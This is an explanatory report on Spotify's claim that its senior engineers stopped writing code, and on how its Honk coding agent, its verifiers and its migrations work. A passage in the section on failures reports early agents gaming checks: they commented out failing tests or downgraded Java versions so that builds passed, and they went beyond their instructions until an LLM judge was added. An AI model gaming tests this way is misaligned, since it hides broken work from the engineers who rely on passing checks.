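# Spotify's claim that its best engineers stopped writing code in December 2025

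## What did Söderström say, and what did the reports change?

Spotify is a Swedish company that streams music, podcasts and audiobooks. It launched its service in 2008. Spotify (2026) reported on 10 February 2026 that it had 751 million monthly users and 290 million paying subscribers at the end of 2025. Its founder, Daniel Ek, stepped back from daily management on 1 January 2026 to become executive chairman. His deputies Alex Norström, who had run the business side, and Gustav Söderström, who had run product and technology, took over as co-chief executives. Spotify (2025) announced the change in September 2025 and presented it as a change of titles, since the two had largely led the company since 2023.

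The call with investors on 10 February covered the first results under the new chiefs, according to Reuters' *Spotify forecasts profit above estimates* (2026). On such calls, executives read prepared remarks, then take questions from the analysts who rate the company's shares. Spotify's analysts typed their questions into an online tool, where participants could vote for the ones they wanted answered. Bryan Goldberg, the head of investor relations, read them out. The transcript from MarketBeat (2026) records this procedure and the time of each answer.

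A codebase is the source code from which a company builds its product. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and repeats until a task is done or it reaches a limit. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent that engineers can use interactively or build into other systems. Spotify's own agent, Honk, runs Anthropic's Claude models inside Spotify's software. Honk is a background coding agent, which means it works on a server without a person watching each step and returns a finished proposal.

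That proposal takes the form of a pull request, a set of code changes that goes through checks and review before it joins the main codebase. Accepting a pull request is called merging it. Deployment comes afterwards, when the company releases the changed software to the systems users rely on. A pull request can fail at any of these points, so counts of code written, changes merged and features that listeners receive measure different things.

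### The answer to KeyBanc

About 51 minutes into the call, Goldberg read a question from Justin Patterson, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc. Patterson asked how agentic coding was changing "product velocity", and what generative AI could mean for engineers' productivity and Spotify's investment in research and development.

Söderström began with Christmas, which he called "a singular event in terms of AI productivity". He said he had spent his whole holiday coding and thought most people in tech had done the same. He said much had happened in December, including the arrival in Claude Code of Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, and "we crossed the threshold where things just started working". The remark that made the news came next. In Complete Music Update's *Spotify Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he begins "when I speak to my most senior engineers, the best developers we had",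 and continues, "they actually say that they haven't written a single line of code since December." He added, "They actually only generate code and supervise it." MarketBeat's separate transcript has the same words.

Söderström's December date is slightly late for the model's release. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, an entry in the research group's register of AI models, gives the release date as 24 November 2025. Anthropic upgraded Claude Code at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) describes a planning mode, in which the agent asks clarifying questions and writes an editable plan before it starts, and a desktop version that runs several sessions in parallel. The discrepancy is minor, and Söderström may only have meant that people at Spotify felt the difference in December.

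Spotify's usage data broadly support Söderström on the timing. *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026), a later post on the company's engineering blog, reports that use of Claude Code rose sharply with the Opus 4.5 release. It also says that overall use of AI tools dipped around the holidays, which doesn't fit well with his picture of an industry coding through Christmas. However, the company's figures might not include work that people did at home on private accounts.

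Taken literally, the claim is much narrower than it sounds. Söderström was repeating what other people had told him. He gave no number, no names and no definition of "most senior", so the claim could describe half a dozen people or several hundred. They were his own staff, and he had just spent his holiday using the same tools, so any doubters were unlikely to speak up. The period was also short, at most ten weeks including Christmas.

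Experienced developers were already making the architectural decisions before agents arrived, as heise online's *Spotify Co-CEO* pointed out in its report on the remark. Giving up coding is a smaller change for someone who largely designs and reviews than for a junior engineer who writes code all day. What senior engineers do is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the workforce, and Söderström did not offer it as one. He did not say that Spotify's other engineers had stopped writing code, and he gave no figure for the share of code that AI now writes.

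Söderström said the senior engineers generate code and supervise it, which means a person still decides what to ask for and what to do with the result. He did not say they had stopped working on code. He also didn't define "supervise", which could mean reading every changed line before a merge or just glancing at passing test results. The difference matters to anyone worried about the quality of the software, but nobody on the call asked which he meant, and Goldberg moved on to a question about profit margins.

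Most of Söderström's answer to Patterson was a forecast. He expected engineering, product and design practices all to change, painfully for many companies. He said it was hard to plan because the change was still under way. A tool that Spotify built now might be useless in a month because one of the big AI providers offered the same thing. But code was getting so cheap to write that a company should probably build the tool anyway. He expected software companies to produce "massively more software", limited eventually by "the amount of change that consumers are comfortable with" rather than by engineers.

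He also addressed a fear that was then depressing the value of software companies, that customers would soon write their own programs instead of paying for them. He said that everyone had expected to have their own web page in the early days of the internet, but there turned out to be very few. When friction falls, he argued, things "tend to aggregate, not disaggregate". This part of the answer mattered most to shareholders, because easier coding hurts a software company if anyone can copy its product but helps it if users stay with the products they know. Söderström argued for the second outcome, at least for consumer products, but the analogy was his only support. Patterson had asked directly about research and development spending, but Söderström did not give a figure or say whether it would rise or fall.

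Some minutes before the forecast, Rich Greenfield of LightShed Partners asked what had changed since Ek stepped back. Söderström said that with "productivity on tap", a company needs very good plans to keep its agents busy, whereas many companies believe that AI frees them from planning. On that view, a software company can run short of decisions about what to build well before its customers lose patience.

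### The engineer on the morning commute

The other widely repeated part of the call, a story about an engineer using a phone, comes from different passages. Söderström first told it in his prepared remarks, after asking whether Spotify could keep up its pace of new releases. An engineer on the way to work uses Slack, the workplace messaging app, to tell Claude to fix a bug or add a feature to the iPhone app. When Claude finishes, the engineer receives a new version of the app on the phone through Slack and can "merge it to production" before reaching the office. Söderström said this was Honk, and that "key AI partners" had told Spotify its work in this area was industry-leading.

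He came back to it when Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how AI was changing the company's internal processes. This time the engineer was on a bus or a train, and Söderström added that Honk sends back a QR code, which the engineer uses to open the test version and try the change. If it looks right, the engineer can merge it without getting off. "This is speeding us up tremendously," he said, again without giving a figure. In Complete Music Update's transcript, he says that Honk does this "using Claude Code", while MarketBeat's has only "using code", very probably a mishearing.

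Söderström never connected the commuter to the senior engineers. He told the commuter story with the verb "can" throughout, describing something that Honk makes possible. He did not say how often anyone at Spotify ships a feature from a bus, or how large such features are. His remark about December concerns what certain people do every working day, and it doesn't mention a phone. An engineer could easily fit one description and not the other, for instance by using Claude Code at a desk and never using Honk.

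"Merge it to production" also combines merging and release, two steps that engineers usually keep separate. Merging puts a change into the main codebase. Listeners using a phone app generally get the change only after the company releases a new version and they install it. The commuter in the story has finished her own part of the job when she reaches the office, but the public may not see the result for some time.

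### How the story changed in the retelling

Much of the coverage goes back to a single report by the technology site TechCrunch. TechSpot credited it for the story, as did Android Authority in an article on 12 February. Five outlets that print the same sentence therefore don't confirm it independently, and they could all repeat an early error.

The most common change was to extend the claim from Spotify's most experienced engineers to its engineers in general. Music In Africa's *Spotify uses AI to write most of its code, CEO reveals* reported Söderström as saying that "Spotify engineers" had not written a line since December, and its headline added a claim he never made, that AI writes "most" of the company's code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Spotify Developers Haven’t Written a ‘Single Line of Code Since December’ 2025* (2026) also dropped the limit in its title. PPC Land's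 *Spotify engineers haven't coded since December as AI transforms development* (2026) did too, though its first sentence restored it. A reader who saw only the headlines would have taken the claim to cover all of Spotify's roughly 2,900 engineers.

The reports also tended to leave out supervision. TechSpot wrote that the best developers were "leaving all the work to AI". PPC Land wrote that Spotify's internal system handled "all development work", with developers running the entire coding process from their phones on the way to the office. That last detail treats the commuter and the senior engineers as the same people. Further down, PPC Land did quote the sentence about generating and supervising code, so readers could correct the impression its opening gave. heise online quoted the remark in full, with "monitor" for "supervise" because the quote had been translated into German and back.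 It reported that critics online were calling the practice a loss of control, but heise itself wrote that control had become more important than ever at Spotify, and compared the senior developers to football coaches who no longer play.

TechSpot also ran two separate remarks together. After quoting Söderström on how Honk was speeding up development, it reported that he "continued" by describing a dataset that nobody else was building and that improved "every time we retrain our models". A reader would conclude that Spotify was training its own coding AI on a unique dataset. He had made the dataset remark about seven minutes before the one on Honk, in reply to a different analyst, Jessica Reif Ehrlich of Bank of America, who had asked about AI in Spotify's products. The dataset links ordinary language to music and has no bearing on how Spotify writes software. His example was the phrase "workout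 music", which usually means hip-hop to an American, electronic dance music to a European and quite possibly death metal to a Scandinavian, so only a service with hundreds of millions of listeners can learn what a given person means by it. Music In Africa, despite its errors about the engineers, described the dataset correctly.

Music In Africa attributed the rapid arrival of new features to Honk, and TechSpot also focused on Honk, although both mentioned that Claude Code powers it. In his answer to Patterson, however, Söderström attributed the threshold to developments in December, including Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. He then mentioned Honk as an example of the systems Spotify had already started building for such a moment. The dates support his account. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), its first blog post about Honk, appeared in November 2025, and heise reported that Spotify had moved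 the system onto Anthropic's agent software that July. Since Honk was already in use that summer, it cannot by itself explain why senior engineers stopped writing code in the winter. A better model could explain the timing, and it would have improved both Honk and the engineers' own Claude Code sessions.

In *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, for Fortune, Nolan (2026) reported that Söderström said Spotify had shipped more than 50 features in 2025 "using these workflows". Söderström had mentioned the features at the start of his prepared remarks, well before he discussed Honk, and did not say how engineers had built them. Most of the features could not have been built with these workflows if things only "started working" in the last weeks of the year. The inference is understandable, though, because he later said that the new tools let Spotify move faster. PPC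 Land also made a dating error, placing the release of Opus 4.5 in December 2024, a year too early.

### Who gains from the claim

Söderström's audience needed persuading that AI would help Spotify. Stephen Cahall of Wells Fargo observed on the same call that Spotify's shares had fallen by about a third in three months, and that the market seemed to expect AI to hurt the company. Greenfield described the pessimists' view that services such as Suno and Udio, which generate songs on request, might become streaming services themselves and take Spotify's listeners. In his prepared remarks, Söderström said that he expected a lot of questions on AI and had no doubt Spotify would be one of its big beneficiaries. His story about elite engineers who had already adopted the new way of working fit that argument well.

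Complete Music Update (2026), a music trade publication, ran a sharply critical analysis the next day. It counted at least ten questions about AI among those analysts submitted. It also compared Söderström's account of his Christmas with Claude to the talk of a man in love, and asked whether anyone around him was questioning his enthusiasm. The piece is partly a joke, but the question is fair, because the statement rests on one executive's impression of his conversations.

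The shares recovered that day, rising nearly 18 per cent according to Reuters, which attributed the rise to a higher profit forecast than analysts had expected. ChannelNews' *Spotify Shares Surge As User Growth Smashes Forecasts And Profits Climb* also pointed to record user growth. Neither report attributed the rise to the remark about coding.

Spotify also sells Honk to other companies, together with Fleetshift, the tool it uses to make one change across thousands of software components. Both come as part of Spotify Portal, a commercial product based on Backstage, the company's developer portal. Spotify's *Meet Fleetshift* is the sales page, and the engineering post about the jump in Claude Code use ends by inviting interested organisations to request a demonstration. A Spotify webinar presents Honk as the last step on a path that starts with Backstage, and urges viewers to start with Spotify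 Portal. Praise for Honk, including the praise from unnamed "AI partners" that Söderström passed on to investors, is therefore advertising for a product Spotify sells.

Anthropic supplies the model and has its own reasons to spread the story. Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, was on the programme of Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, and Anthropic's *Coding is no longer the constraint* (2026) promotes the recording. Spotify's *Let’s Talk Agentic Development* recounts a live event the two companies held together.

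The best first-hand support for Söderström's remark comes from this same joint publicity. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, an interview on a page that also invites readers to contact the sales team, Gustavsson told Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that Opus 4.5 had been the real breakthrough in his own programming. Before it, he had a "smart autocomplete"; afterwards, he could hand over real problems with only a rough description. In September 2025, Cherny had predicted to him that nobody would be using an IDE, the program programmers write code in, by the end of the year. Gustavsson thought this was crazy but didn't say so. Two months later, he found that he had stopped using one. He is a named engineer of the highest rank describing his own work, and his dates match Söderström's, but he is only one engineer and did not say how many of his colleagues had also stopped using an IDE.

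## How does Honk turn a request into a code change?

Honk grew out of an older system for routine maintenance. Spotify keeps its code in thousands of repositories, each a separate store of files with a record of every change, and a particular team owns each software component. A few years ago the company noticed that its code was growing seven times faster than its number of engineers. Engineers were spending more and more of their time on upkeep, including migrations such as moving to a newer version of Java or replacing an outdated library. Gustavsson said in the *Office Hours* interview, published by Anthropic, that Spotify used to send migration instructions to hundreds of teams, and each team carried them out by hand. Each migration took months, the company finished perhaps ten a year, and migrations were engineers' top complaint in internal surveys.

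### Scripts that edit thousands of components

Spotify now automates much of this work with a system called Fleet Management, which uses a tool called Fleetshift to make the changes. Spotify dates its main investment in the idea to 2021. By its account, an engineer writes a small program that edits code and gives Fleetshift a list of repositories. Fleetshift copies each repository, runs the program on the copy, notes which files changed and opens a pull request. It uses spare capacity on the company's own servers, so changing a thousand repositories takes an engineer little more effort than changing ten. A companion tool, Fleetsweep, can test the change before any other team receives a pull request. It applies the edit to a temporary copy of each repository, called a branch, runs the tests there and reports which repositories would break.

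Spotify built a service that merges an automated change without human review once it has passed every test, because thousands of pull requests achieve little if they wait weeks for a reviewer. The service works only during the owning team's working hours, and the author of the change decides whether to use it. A team that objects has to opt out and give a reason. When Spotify described the service, teams had opted out only about 50 of thousands of repositories, and many teams were asking why other automated changes weren't merged automatically too.

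By June 2026, Spotify had merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority without a person involved. Spotify reported in its first post about Honk that Fleet Management had produced about half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. Ordinary scripts without AI were therefore writing a large share of Spotify's code changes well over a year before Söderström's remark.

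Scripts are hard to write because the programmer has to foresee every case. Spotify's updater for Java libraries only has to find the file that lists a component's libraries and raise the version numbers, but handling all the exceptions took more than 20,000 lines of code. Editing the program code itself is harder still. Gustavsson gave the example of replacing a method, a named piece of code that other code calls. Programmers might call it in five different ways, and the script has to recognise all of them. Few teams had the time or skill to write such scripts, so most automated changes stayed simple.

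Two Spotify engineers, Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic, quantified this limit at a software conference in March 2026. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), they said scripts had cut migration time from nearly a year to under a week for 70 per cent of the fleet, but the remaining 30 per cent proved extremely difficult. Unfinished migrations also left old and new ways of doing the same job side by side, so the next script had even more cases to handle.

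### From open-source agents to Claude Code

In February 2025 Spotify began to investigate whether an AI agent could replace the scripts. It planned to leave the rest of Fleet Management unchanged. An engineer would describe the change in ordinary language, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind Claude, would make the edits. Gustavsson recalled earlier attempts, in which his colleagues showed a model some code and asked for the finished change in one step. He said these failed partly because the models weren't good enough and partly because Spotify's approach was naive.

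The team started with the open-source agents Goose and Aider. Part 2 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from 24 November 2025, describes them as impressive at first, able to explore and edit a codebase from just a prompt. But the team couldn't get them to produce mergeable pull requests reliably across thousands of repositories.

Spotify then built its own loop around an LLM. The user supplied a prompt and a list of files. The model edited the files, the build system built and tested the result, and any errors went back to the model. This continued until the tests passed or the loop reached its limits of ten turns per session and three session retries. It worked well for small jobs, such as changing a single line or a configuration setting.

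Larger jobs exposed two faults in the design. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and users had to select that text by writing a search command. A search that was too broad returned more text than the window could hold, while one that was too narrow left out code the model needed.

The home-made loop also had trouble with changes that spread across files. If an engineer changes a method so that it requires an extra piece of information, all the code that calls the method has to supply it, and those calls may sit in dozens of files. The loop often ran out of turns before finishing such a change. The context window also filled up as the session went on, and after a few turns the model would lose track of the original task.

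Claude Code dealt with both faults. It keeps a to-do list, can start additional agents for parts of a job, and doesn't need the user to dictate every step. According to Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK*, Spotify adopted the Claude Agent SDK that July, a toolkit for building Claude Code into other systems. By late November Spotify had used Claude Code for about 50 migrations, and Claude Code had produced most of the background agent's merged pull requests. Spotify called it its best-performing agent, but also wrote that it had no structured way to evaluate prompts or models and was working mostly by intuition, so that ranking reflects experience more than measurement. Spotify also kept its own software around the agent, so it can switch to another model or agent without engineers having to learn a new tool.

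The site Tech Trenches has criticised Honk as a thin wrapper around Claude Code that runs for "ten turns, three retries" and then opens a pull request. Those limits belonged to a loop that Spotify built itself and later replaced with Claude Code. Spotify says the current system has a set number of attempts, but doesn't give the number. Tech Trenches has better support for its argument that Honk is a layer on top of a much larger automation system. It cites 652,000 automated pull requests from Fleet Management in 2024 alone, compared with the roughly 1,500 that Honk had merged in total by November 2025.

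### One request from start to finish

In Spotify's published example, an engineer prompts the agent to replace AutoValue, a Java library for defining simple data objects, with records, a newer Java feature that does the same job. The engineer describes the code that should exist at the end and includes a few examples. The prompt should also cover when to do nothing, because some repositories may use a version of Java too old to have records. Spotify stores such prompts alongside its code and tracks changes to them the same way. Fleetshift then runs the prompt against every repository on the list, just as it would run a script.

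A request for a single change usually starts in Slack. According to Spotify's report of a joint event with Anthropic in March 2026, Gustavsson said people typically discuss a problem there, then mention Honk in the conversation and tell it to solve the problem. In the design Spotify described in 2025, one agent talks to the user, gathers the details and writes a prompt. It passes the prompt to a separate coding agent, which doesn't talk to the user.

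The coding agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on Spotify's servers with few permissions. Until Honk v2, it had very few tools. It could read and edit the files in the repository, run a short list of approved commands such as a text search, and use a restricted version of Git, the program that records changes to code. It could not upload its changes, which was left to separate software. It also could not search the company's other code or its documentation, so the prompt had to contain everything the agent needed. Part 3 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from 9 December 2025, gives predictability as the main reason for these restrictions and better security as a side benefit.

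After making some edits, the agent can call a tool named "verify", which starts one or more verifiers. These are programs that format, build or test the change and report errors. The contents of the repository determine which verifiers run. For instance, a file called pom.xml activates the verifier for Maven, a Java build system. If the build fails, the agent receives the relevant errors, edits the code and tries again. All the relevant verifiers also run when the agent tries to finish, whether or not it has called them before. If any fails at that point, Honk does not open a pull request and the user gets an error message.

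Spotify does not tell the agent which verifiers exist or what they do, because its thousands of repositories have very different build set-ups. An agent that had to work out each one would use up its context window and might still get it wrong. Build systems also print a lot of irrelevant text, so the verifiers return only the most important error messages, or a very short note if everything passed. Spotify's December post describes fixed search patterns for picking out the errors, but ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of the March conference talk, reports that the team found such rules too complex to maintain across so many build systems and gave the job to another LLM.

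Hiding the verifiers does little to prevent cheating, because the tests are in the repository and the agent can edit them. InfoQ reported that early agents disabled failing tests by commenting them out, or downgraded a project to an older version of Java so the build would pass. A verifier that only checks whether the tests passed will accept both changes.

Spotify added an LLM (large language model) judge to catch this. After all the other verifiers had run, the judge compared the proposed change with the original prompt and could reject the change. Most often it did so because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by reorganising code that nobody had asked it to touch. Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected changes in about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself in half of those.

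If the change got through, Spotify's software uploaded it and opened a pull request, which then went through the same process as a human engineer's. Continuous integration (CI) automatically built and tested the change, and the team that owned the code reviewed it and decided whether to merge it.

### A change can pass every test and still be wrong

Spotify distinguishes three ways the agent can fail. The least serious is that it produces no pull request, in which case someone may have to make the change by hand. A pull request that fails CI is more frustrating, because an engineer has to decide whether half-broken code is worth fixing. The company considers a pull request that passes CI but does the wrong thing the most serious failure, because reviewers struggle to spot such errors among thousands of similar changes, and merging one can break the product.

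More testing of the same kind won't solve that last problem, because the verifiers and CI both rely on the tests a team has written for its component and miss whatever those tests miss. Scripts have the same weakness. Singer reported in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* in September 2026 that an automated library upgrade had passed Spotify's checks that year but failed in production. The judge, by contrast, compared the change with the request, so it could catch a deleted test that CI would not detect.

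Spotify nevertheless removed the judge. The December post describes it as part of the standard process, but Kelly-Fenton and Mitic told the conference in March that it was gone. They said it had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes, and that instructions in the prompt to verify the work were now enough. Gustavsson said in the Anthropic interview that the models had improved until Honk no longer needed a judge. Both accounts may be true, but Spotify hadn't tested the judge's accuracy when it published the rejection rate. Some of the quarter of changes the judge rejected were probably good, and nobody outside the company can tell how many.

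Gustavsson also said, quoting from memory, that the judge had raised the success rate of Honk's pull requests from roughly 20–30 per cent to 80 per cent. These numbers don't fit the rejection rate from December. Suppose 30 out of 100 pull requests were good before Spotify added the judge. If the judge then rejected 25 of the bad ones and the agent repaired half of those, about 42 of the remaining 87 would be good, which is just under half. So either the jump to 80 per cent comes from an earlier period when the judge rejected far more, or other improvements contributed to it.

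The other big change was to move verification out of the agent's container. The container lacked passwords and software that some tests needed, and because it ran Linux, it couldn't build iPhone apps. ZenML reports that the team at first skipped the tests that wouldn't run, which undermined the purpose of the verifiers. Now Honk uploads its edits to a branch, where Spotify's existing CI systems build and test them, and it opens a pull request only if everything passes. Fleetsweep had long done much the same for scripts. Running CI first should prevent most of the pull requests that used to fail, but it can't catch a bad change that passes inadequate tests.

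### What the migrations achieved

Part 4 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from April 2026, gives the most detailed account of Honk at work. At the end of 2025, a team needed to retire two of the company's most heavily used datasets about users and move everyone to new versions. About 1,800 data pipelines (programs that read data, process it and pass on the result) drew directly on the old datasets, and several thousand more depended on them indirectly. The team had six months and estimated that the work would take about ten engineering weeks by hand.

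The team found the affected code easily because Backstage already listed which pipelines used each dataset, and a code search located their repositories. Explaining the change to Honk took longer. The team first asked Claude to turn a migration guide for humans into instructions for the agent, but the guide left gaps, and Honk often guessed wrong when matching old data fields to new ones. The team then listed every match in tables, and the results improved for most repositories. Where the right match depended on how a pipeline used the data, Honk left the field unchanged and added a comment linking to the guide for humans.

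The pipelines used three frameworks. Those built with BigQuery Runner and dbt looked much the same across the company. The third framework, Scio, gives programmers more freedom, and its pipelines varied so much from team to team that the instructions became unmanageable. Honk couldn't look up documentation for itself at the time, so the team gave up on automating the Scio pipelines. The repositories for the other two frameworks rarely contained tests that ran at build time, so Honk had no way to check its work, and the teams that owned the pipelines had to test the changes by hand before merging them.

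The team rolled out 240 automated pull requests and reported an estimated saving of ten engineering weeks. That equals its estimate for doing the whole migration by hand, but Honk skipped the Scio pipelines and people spent time on the instructions and manual tests, so the true saving was probably smaller. Spotify doesn't say how many of the 1,800 pipelines the pull requests covered, and one pull request may cover several, so it is also unclear how much of the migration Honk completed. Ten 40-hour weeks come to about 13 minutes for each of the 1,800 pipelines, or 100 minutes for each pull request. The second seems a more realistic time for careful work by hand, so the estimate may cover only the part that Honk did.

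Spotify's earlier figures for Honk as a whole are harder to check. In November 2025 it reported more than 1,500 merged pull requests and time savings of 60–90 per cent on the migrations it had tried, compared with writing the code by hand. It didn't explain how it measured the savings, or whether the calculation included the time people spent on prompts and reviews. Anthropic used the 90 per cent figure in the title of its case study, but wrote "up to 90%" in the text.

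Kelly-Fenton and Mitic said that by March 2026 Honk took ten days to reach 1,000 merged pull requests, down from three months half a year earlier. That is about nine times the rate, but engineers were by then also using Honk through Slack for various small jobs, so migrations had not necessarily increased ninefold. Even at the new rate, Honk accounted for roughly 100 merged pull requests a day. Gustavsson said in a May talk, according to an unofficial transcript of the recording Spotify shared, that the company ships thousands of automated maintenance changes every day.

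He also said that the latest Java migration across Spotify's backend, the software that runs on its servers, had taken three days. Hundreds of teams used to need weeks or months for such a job, he said, and one engineer could now do it in a few days. Singer later cited the same migration as an example of what agents had made possible. But the comparison makes Honk's contribution look larger than it is, because Fleet Management's scripts had already brought most of the fleet to a new version in under a week. Honk should help with the difficult remainder, but neither Gustavsson nor Singer said how much of that the three days included. Spotify still recommends scripts for simple, well-defined changes. In the version of Fleetshift that it sells, customers choose between a script and Honk for each job.

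### Could the commuter have changed the iPhone app?

Söderström told investors about an engineer who used Honk during a morning commute to change Spotify's iOS app, the version for iPhones. Nine weeks earlier, Honk could not check such a change. Spotify's December post states that Honk's verifiers ran only on Linux and that the company's iOS apps needed machines running Apple's macOS. Anthropic's undated case study, which appears to come from late 2025, also lists macOS and iOS support among Spotify's plans.

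The first technical evidence that this had changed is the talk by Kelly-Fenton and Mitic, which QCon London's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (2026) lists for 17 March. They said iOS builds were one of the problems that had led Spotify to move verification to its CI systems, and that the new setup was already in use. Gustavsson said in May that Honk could run builds on several operating systems, and Spotify repeated this on its blog on 3 June. In the Anthropic interview, he named macOS as one of them and said Claude sometimes used a simulated iPhone to test what it had built.

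Support for iOS therefore arrived between 9 December 2025 and 17 March 2026, though Spotify's posts don't give an exact date. Söderström spoke during that period, on 10 February. His story could have been true even if Honk's own checks did not yet cover iOS. An agent on a Linux machine can still edit an iPhone app's code, and Spotify's ordinary CI could have built the test version that the engineer received by phone. In that case, Honk could not have found and fixed its own build errors before handing over the change, and the engineer on the bus would have had to catch more of the mistakes. Either way, the ability was at most a few weeks old when Söderström presented it to investors, and it may have been closer to a demonstration than to routine use.

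### Honk v2 and shared sessions

Spotify released an early version of Honk v2 in May 2026, during one of its hack weeks. The main addition is that several people can follow an agent's session together and give it feedback, which Gustavsson compared to editing a document in Google Docs. A team building a new feature can also group many sessions into a shared project. An internal tool called Chirp starts and coordinates the sessions, and engineers can join from any device.

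Honk v2 also drops some restrictions that Spotify defended in 2025. Users can now give the agent additional tools, including any of the company's internal ones, although Spotify had argued in November that every extra tool makes an agent less predictable and harder to test. The change should help with jobs like the Scio migration, where the agent needed information that nobody had managed to fit into a prompt. Gustavsson said the models had improved enough to do without the judge, but he gave no success rate for Honk since the judge was removed, or for v2 with the additional tools.

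## What do the engineers do instead, and how many work this way?

Gustavsson has described his own working day more fully than anyone else at Spotify. In the *Office Hours* interview that Anthropic published, he said he has between 5 and 10 terminal tabs (text windows for typing commands) open with Claude Code sessions running in them, and usually several agents working in the background. He spreads the sessions over worktrees, which are separate working copies of the same repository, so two agents can edit the same file without overwriting each other's work. He also keeps ordinary terminals open so he can look at the diff, the list of lines an agent has added or removed.

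Most of this happens in Spotify's monorepos, a few very large repositories that each hold many components. Gustavsson said in the interview that the backend alone has more than 20 million lines, though the figure is 40 million in the transcript of his May talk. He had worried that agents would struggle there because earlier tools had trouble indexing so much code, but Claude Code worked "amazingly well". To change something in one of the thousands of smaller repositories, he opens a temporary session.

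An engineer who works like this spends the day choosing and explaining tasks, checking the results and deciding which to keep. The checking could easily become superficial. If eight agents each finished one change an hour, the engineer would have seven and a half minutes to read each change and write the next request. Gustavsson did not say how long his sessions run or how closely he reads the diffs.

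Reading other people's changes also takes more time than it used to. In the May talk, whose recording Spotify shared, Gustavsson said one of developers' most frequent complaints was "too many freaking PRs [pull requests] to review". Spotify already approves some pull requests automatically and wants people to review the ones where a mistake would matter most, but it is still working out which those are.

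The team that owns a component remains responsible for it, whether a person or an AI wrote the latest change. That team usually designed the component and runs it, so its engineers have to understand code they didn't write. Singer wrote in September that AI had helped Spotify deliver some recent reliability fixes faster, but that the problems still required engineers' judgement and an understanding of the whole system.

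### Sitting with an agent or sending it away

An engineer with a Claude Code session open can watch the agent, interrupt it, answer its questions and change the plan halfway. But Spotify designed Honk to run "without direct human supervision", so an engineer using it mostly judges the finished result.

Söderström's phrase about engineers who "generate code and supervise it" fits the interactive sessions better than it fits Honk. Honk was producing roughly 100 merged pull requests a day in March 2026, and Spotify has about 2,900 engineers. Even if each engineer merged only one pull request every two working days, Honk would account for about 7 per cent of the total. Most of the AI-assisted work at Spotify is therefore probably done the way Gustavsson does it, by a person with several sessions open. Honk v2 blurs the distinction, because engineers can now join a session on the server while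 it is running.

Gustavsson had feared he would dislike working this way. He enjoys solving programming problems so much that he does competitive programming exercises in his spare time, and he thought agents might take that away. He found that he still had problems to solve and cared less than he expected about how he solved them. He can also contribute to unfamiliar codebases that would once have taken him days or weeks to learn. He added that other people would have to make the transition in their own way. A chief architect who can choose his own problems may well find it easier than most.

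### Explaining the task

Much of what the engineers still type is ordinary prose, in the form of prompts. Spotify gave its staff access to the background agent without much training, and two mistakes became common, according to part 2 of Spotify's series on the agent. Some people wrote prompts so general that the agent had to guess what they wanted. Others tried to cover every case, and their prompts failed as soon as the agent met something unexpected. Programmers may be especially prone to the second mistake because a migration script has to cover every case.

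Spotify mainly advises engineers to describe the end result and let Claude Code work out how to reach it. The agent should be able to check that result, ideally by running tests, so "Make this code better" is a bad prompt. This advice depends on the tool. Spotify's earlier in-house agent did best with strict step-by-step instructions, so engineers who had learned to prompt it well had to change how they wrote prompts when Claude Code replaced it.

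A prompt should also specify when the agent should not act, as in the AutoValue example, because agents will attempt even an impossible request. A few concrete code examples strongly influence the outcome. Spotify recommends asking for one change at a time, because a prompt that combines several can fill the agent's context window or leave the work half finished. After the session, the engineer can ask the agent what information was missing and improve the prompt for next time.

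Spotify has published no comparison of prompts written with and without this advice. Describing the end result can also take a lot of work. In Spotify's dataset migration, an engineer who wrote only "move this pipeline to the new dataset" would have described the end result correctly but received wrong code, because Honk also needed the tables of matching fields.

Interactive sessions also need written instructions. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, in which a team explains how its repository works. Engineers maintain these files much as they maintain code, and Gustavsson said Spotify had to revise its files repeatedly before Claude understood the company's tools.

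### Why uniform code helps

A coding agent works out how to do a job partly from the code around it. If an engineer asks Claude to add a backend service, Claude can copy how existing services handle errors or store data. This works well when the services resemble each other, but if they "look ten different ways", Gustavsson said, "Claude is going to be more confused."

Spotify started making its code uniform long before it had agents. One of its oldest engineering principles is that it goes faster when it tries to be world-leading in fewer technologies. Teams that share a set of tools know them better, have fewer small decisions to make and can work on each other's components. A typical backend service therefore uses the same technologies and roughly the same design as the others.

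Backstage helps maintain this order. Before Spotify built it, engineers used roughly a hundred separate internal tools, and Gustavsson recalled that he sometimes couldn't find who owned a broken component. Backstage now lists every component with its owner and documentation. Agents can query it too, so Claude can look up which team owns a piece of code and send that team a question on Slack.

The portal also records what Spotify calls the golden state, the technologies and practices it recommends for each type of component. Teams compare their own components with it in a tool called Soundcheck. Spotify has turned some of the recommendations into lint rules, automatic checks that flag unwanted patterns in code. If Claude writes a call between two services in a way that doesn't suit Spotify's systems, the lint check flags it and Claude corrects the code. Gustavsson said he sees this happen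 all the time in his own sessions. A good lint rule can save an engineer from making the same comment on hundreds of pull requests.

Spotify reports that agents perform "measurably worse" in its more fragmented codebases. It has not published the measurements, and it has a commercial reason to stress the point because it sells Backstage-based tools for standardising code. The codebases may also differ in other ways, such as age or how well teams have tested them.

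In the dataset migration, at least, uniform code mattered more than tests for getting a usable change out of Honk. The agent handled the uniform BigQuery Runner and dbt pipelines, which had hardly any build-time tests, but not the varied Scio pipelines, which had more. Tests mattered for knowing whether a change was right. Varied code should be easier for Honk now that it can use more tools.

### Prototypes by managers

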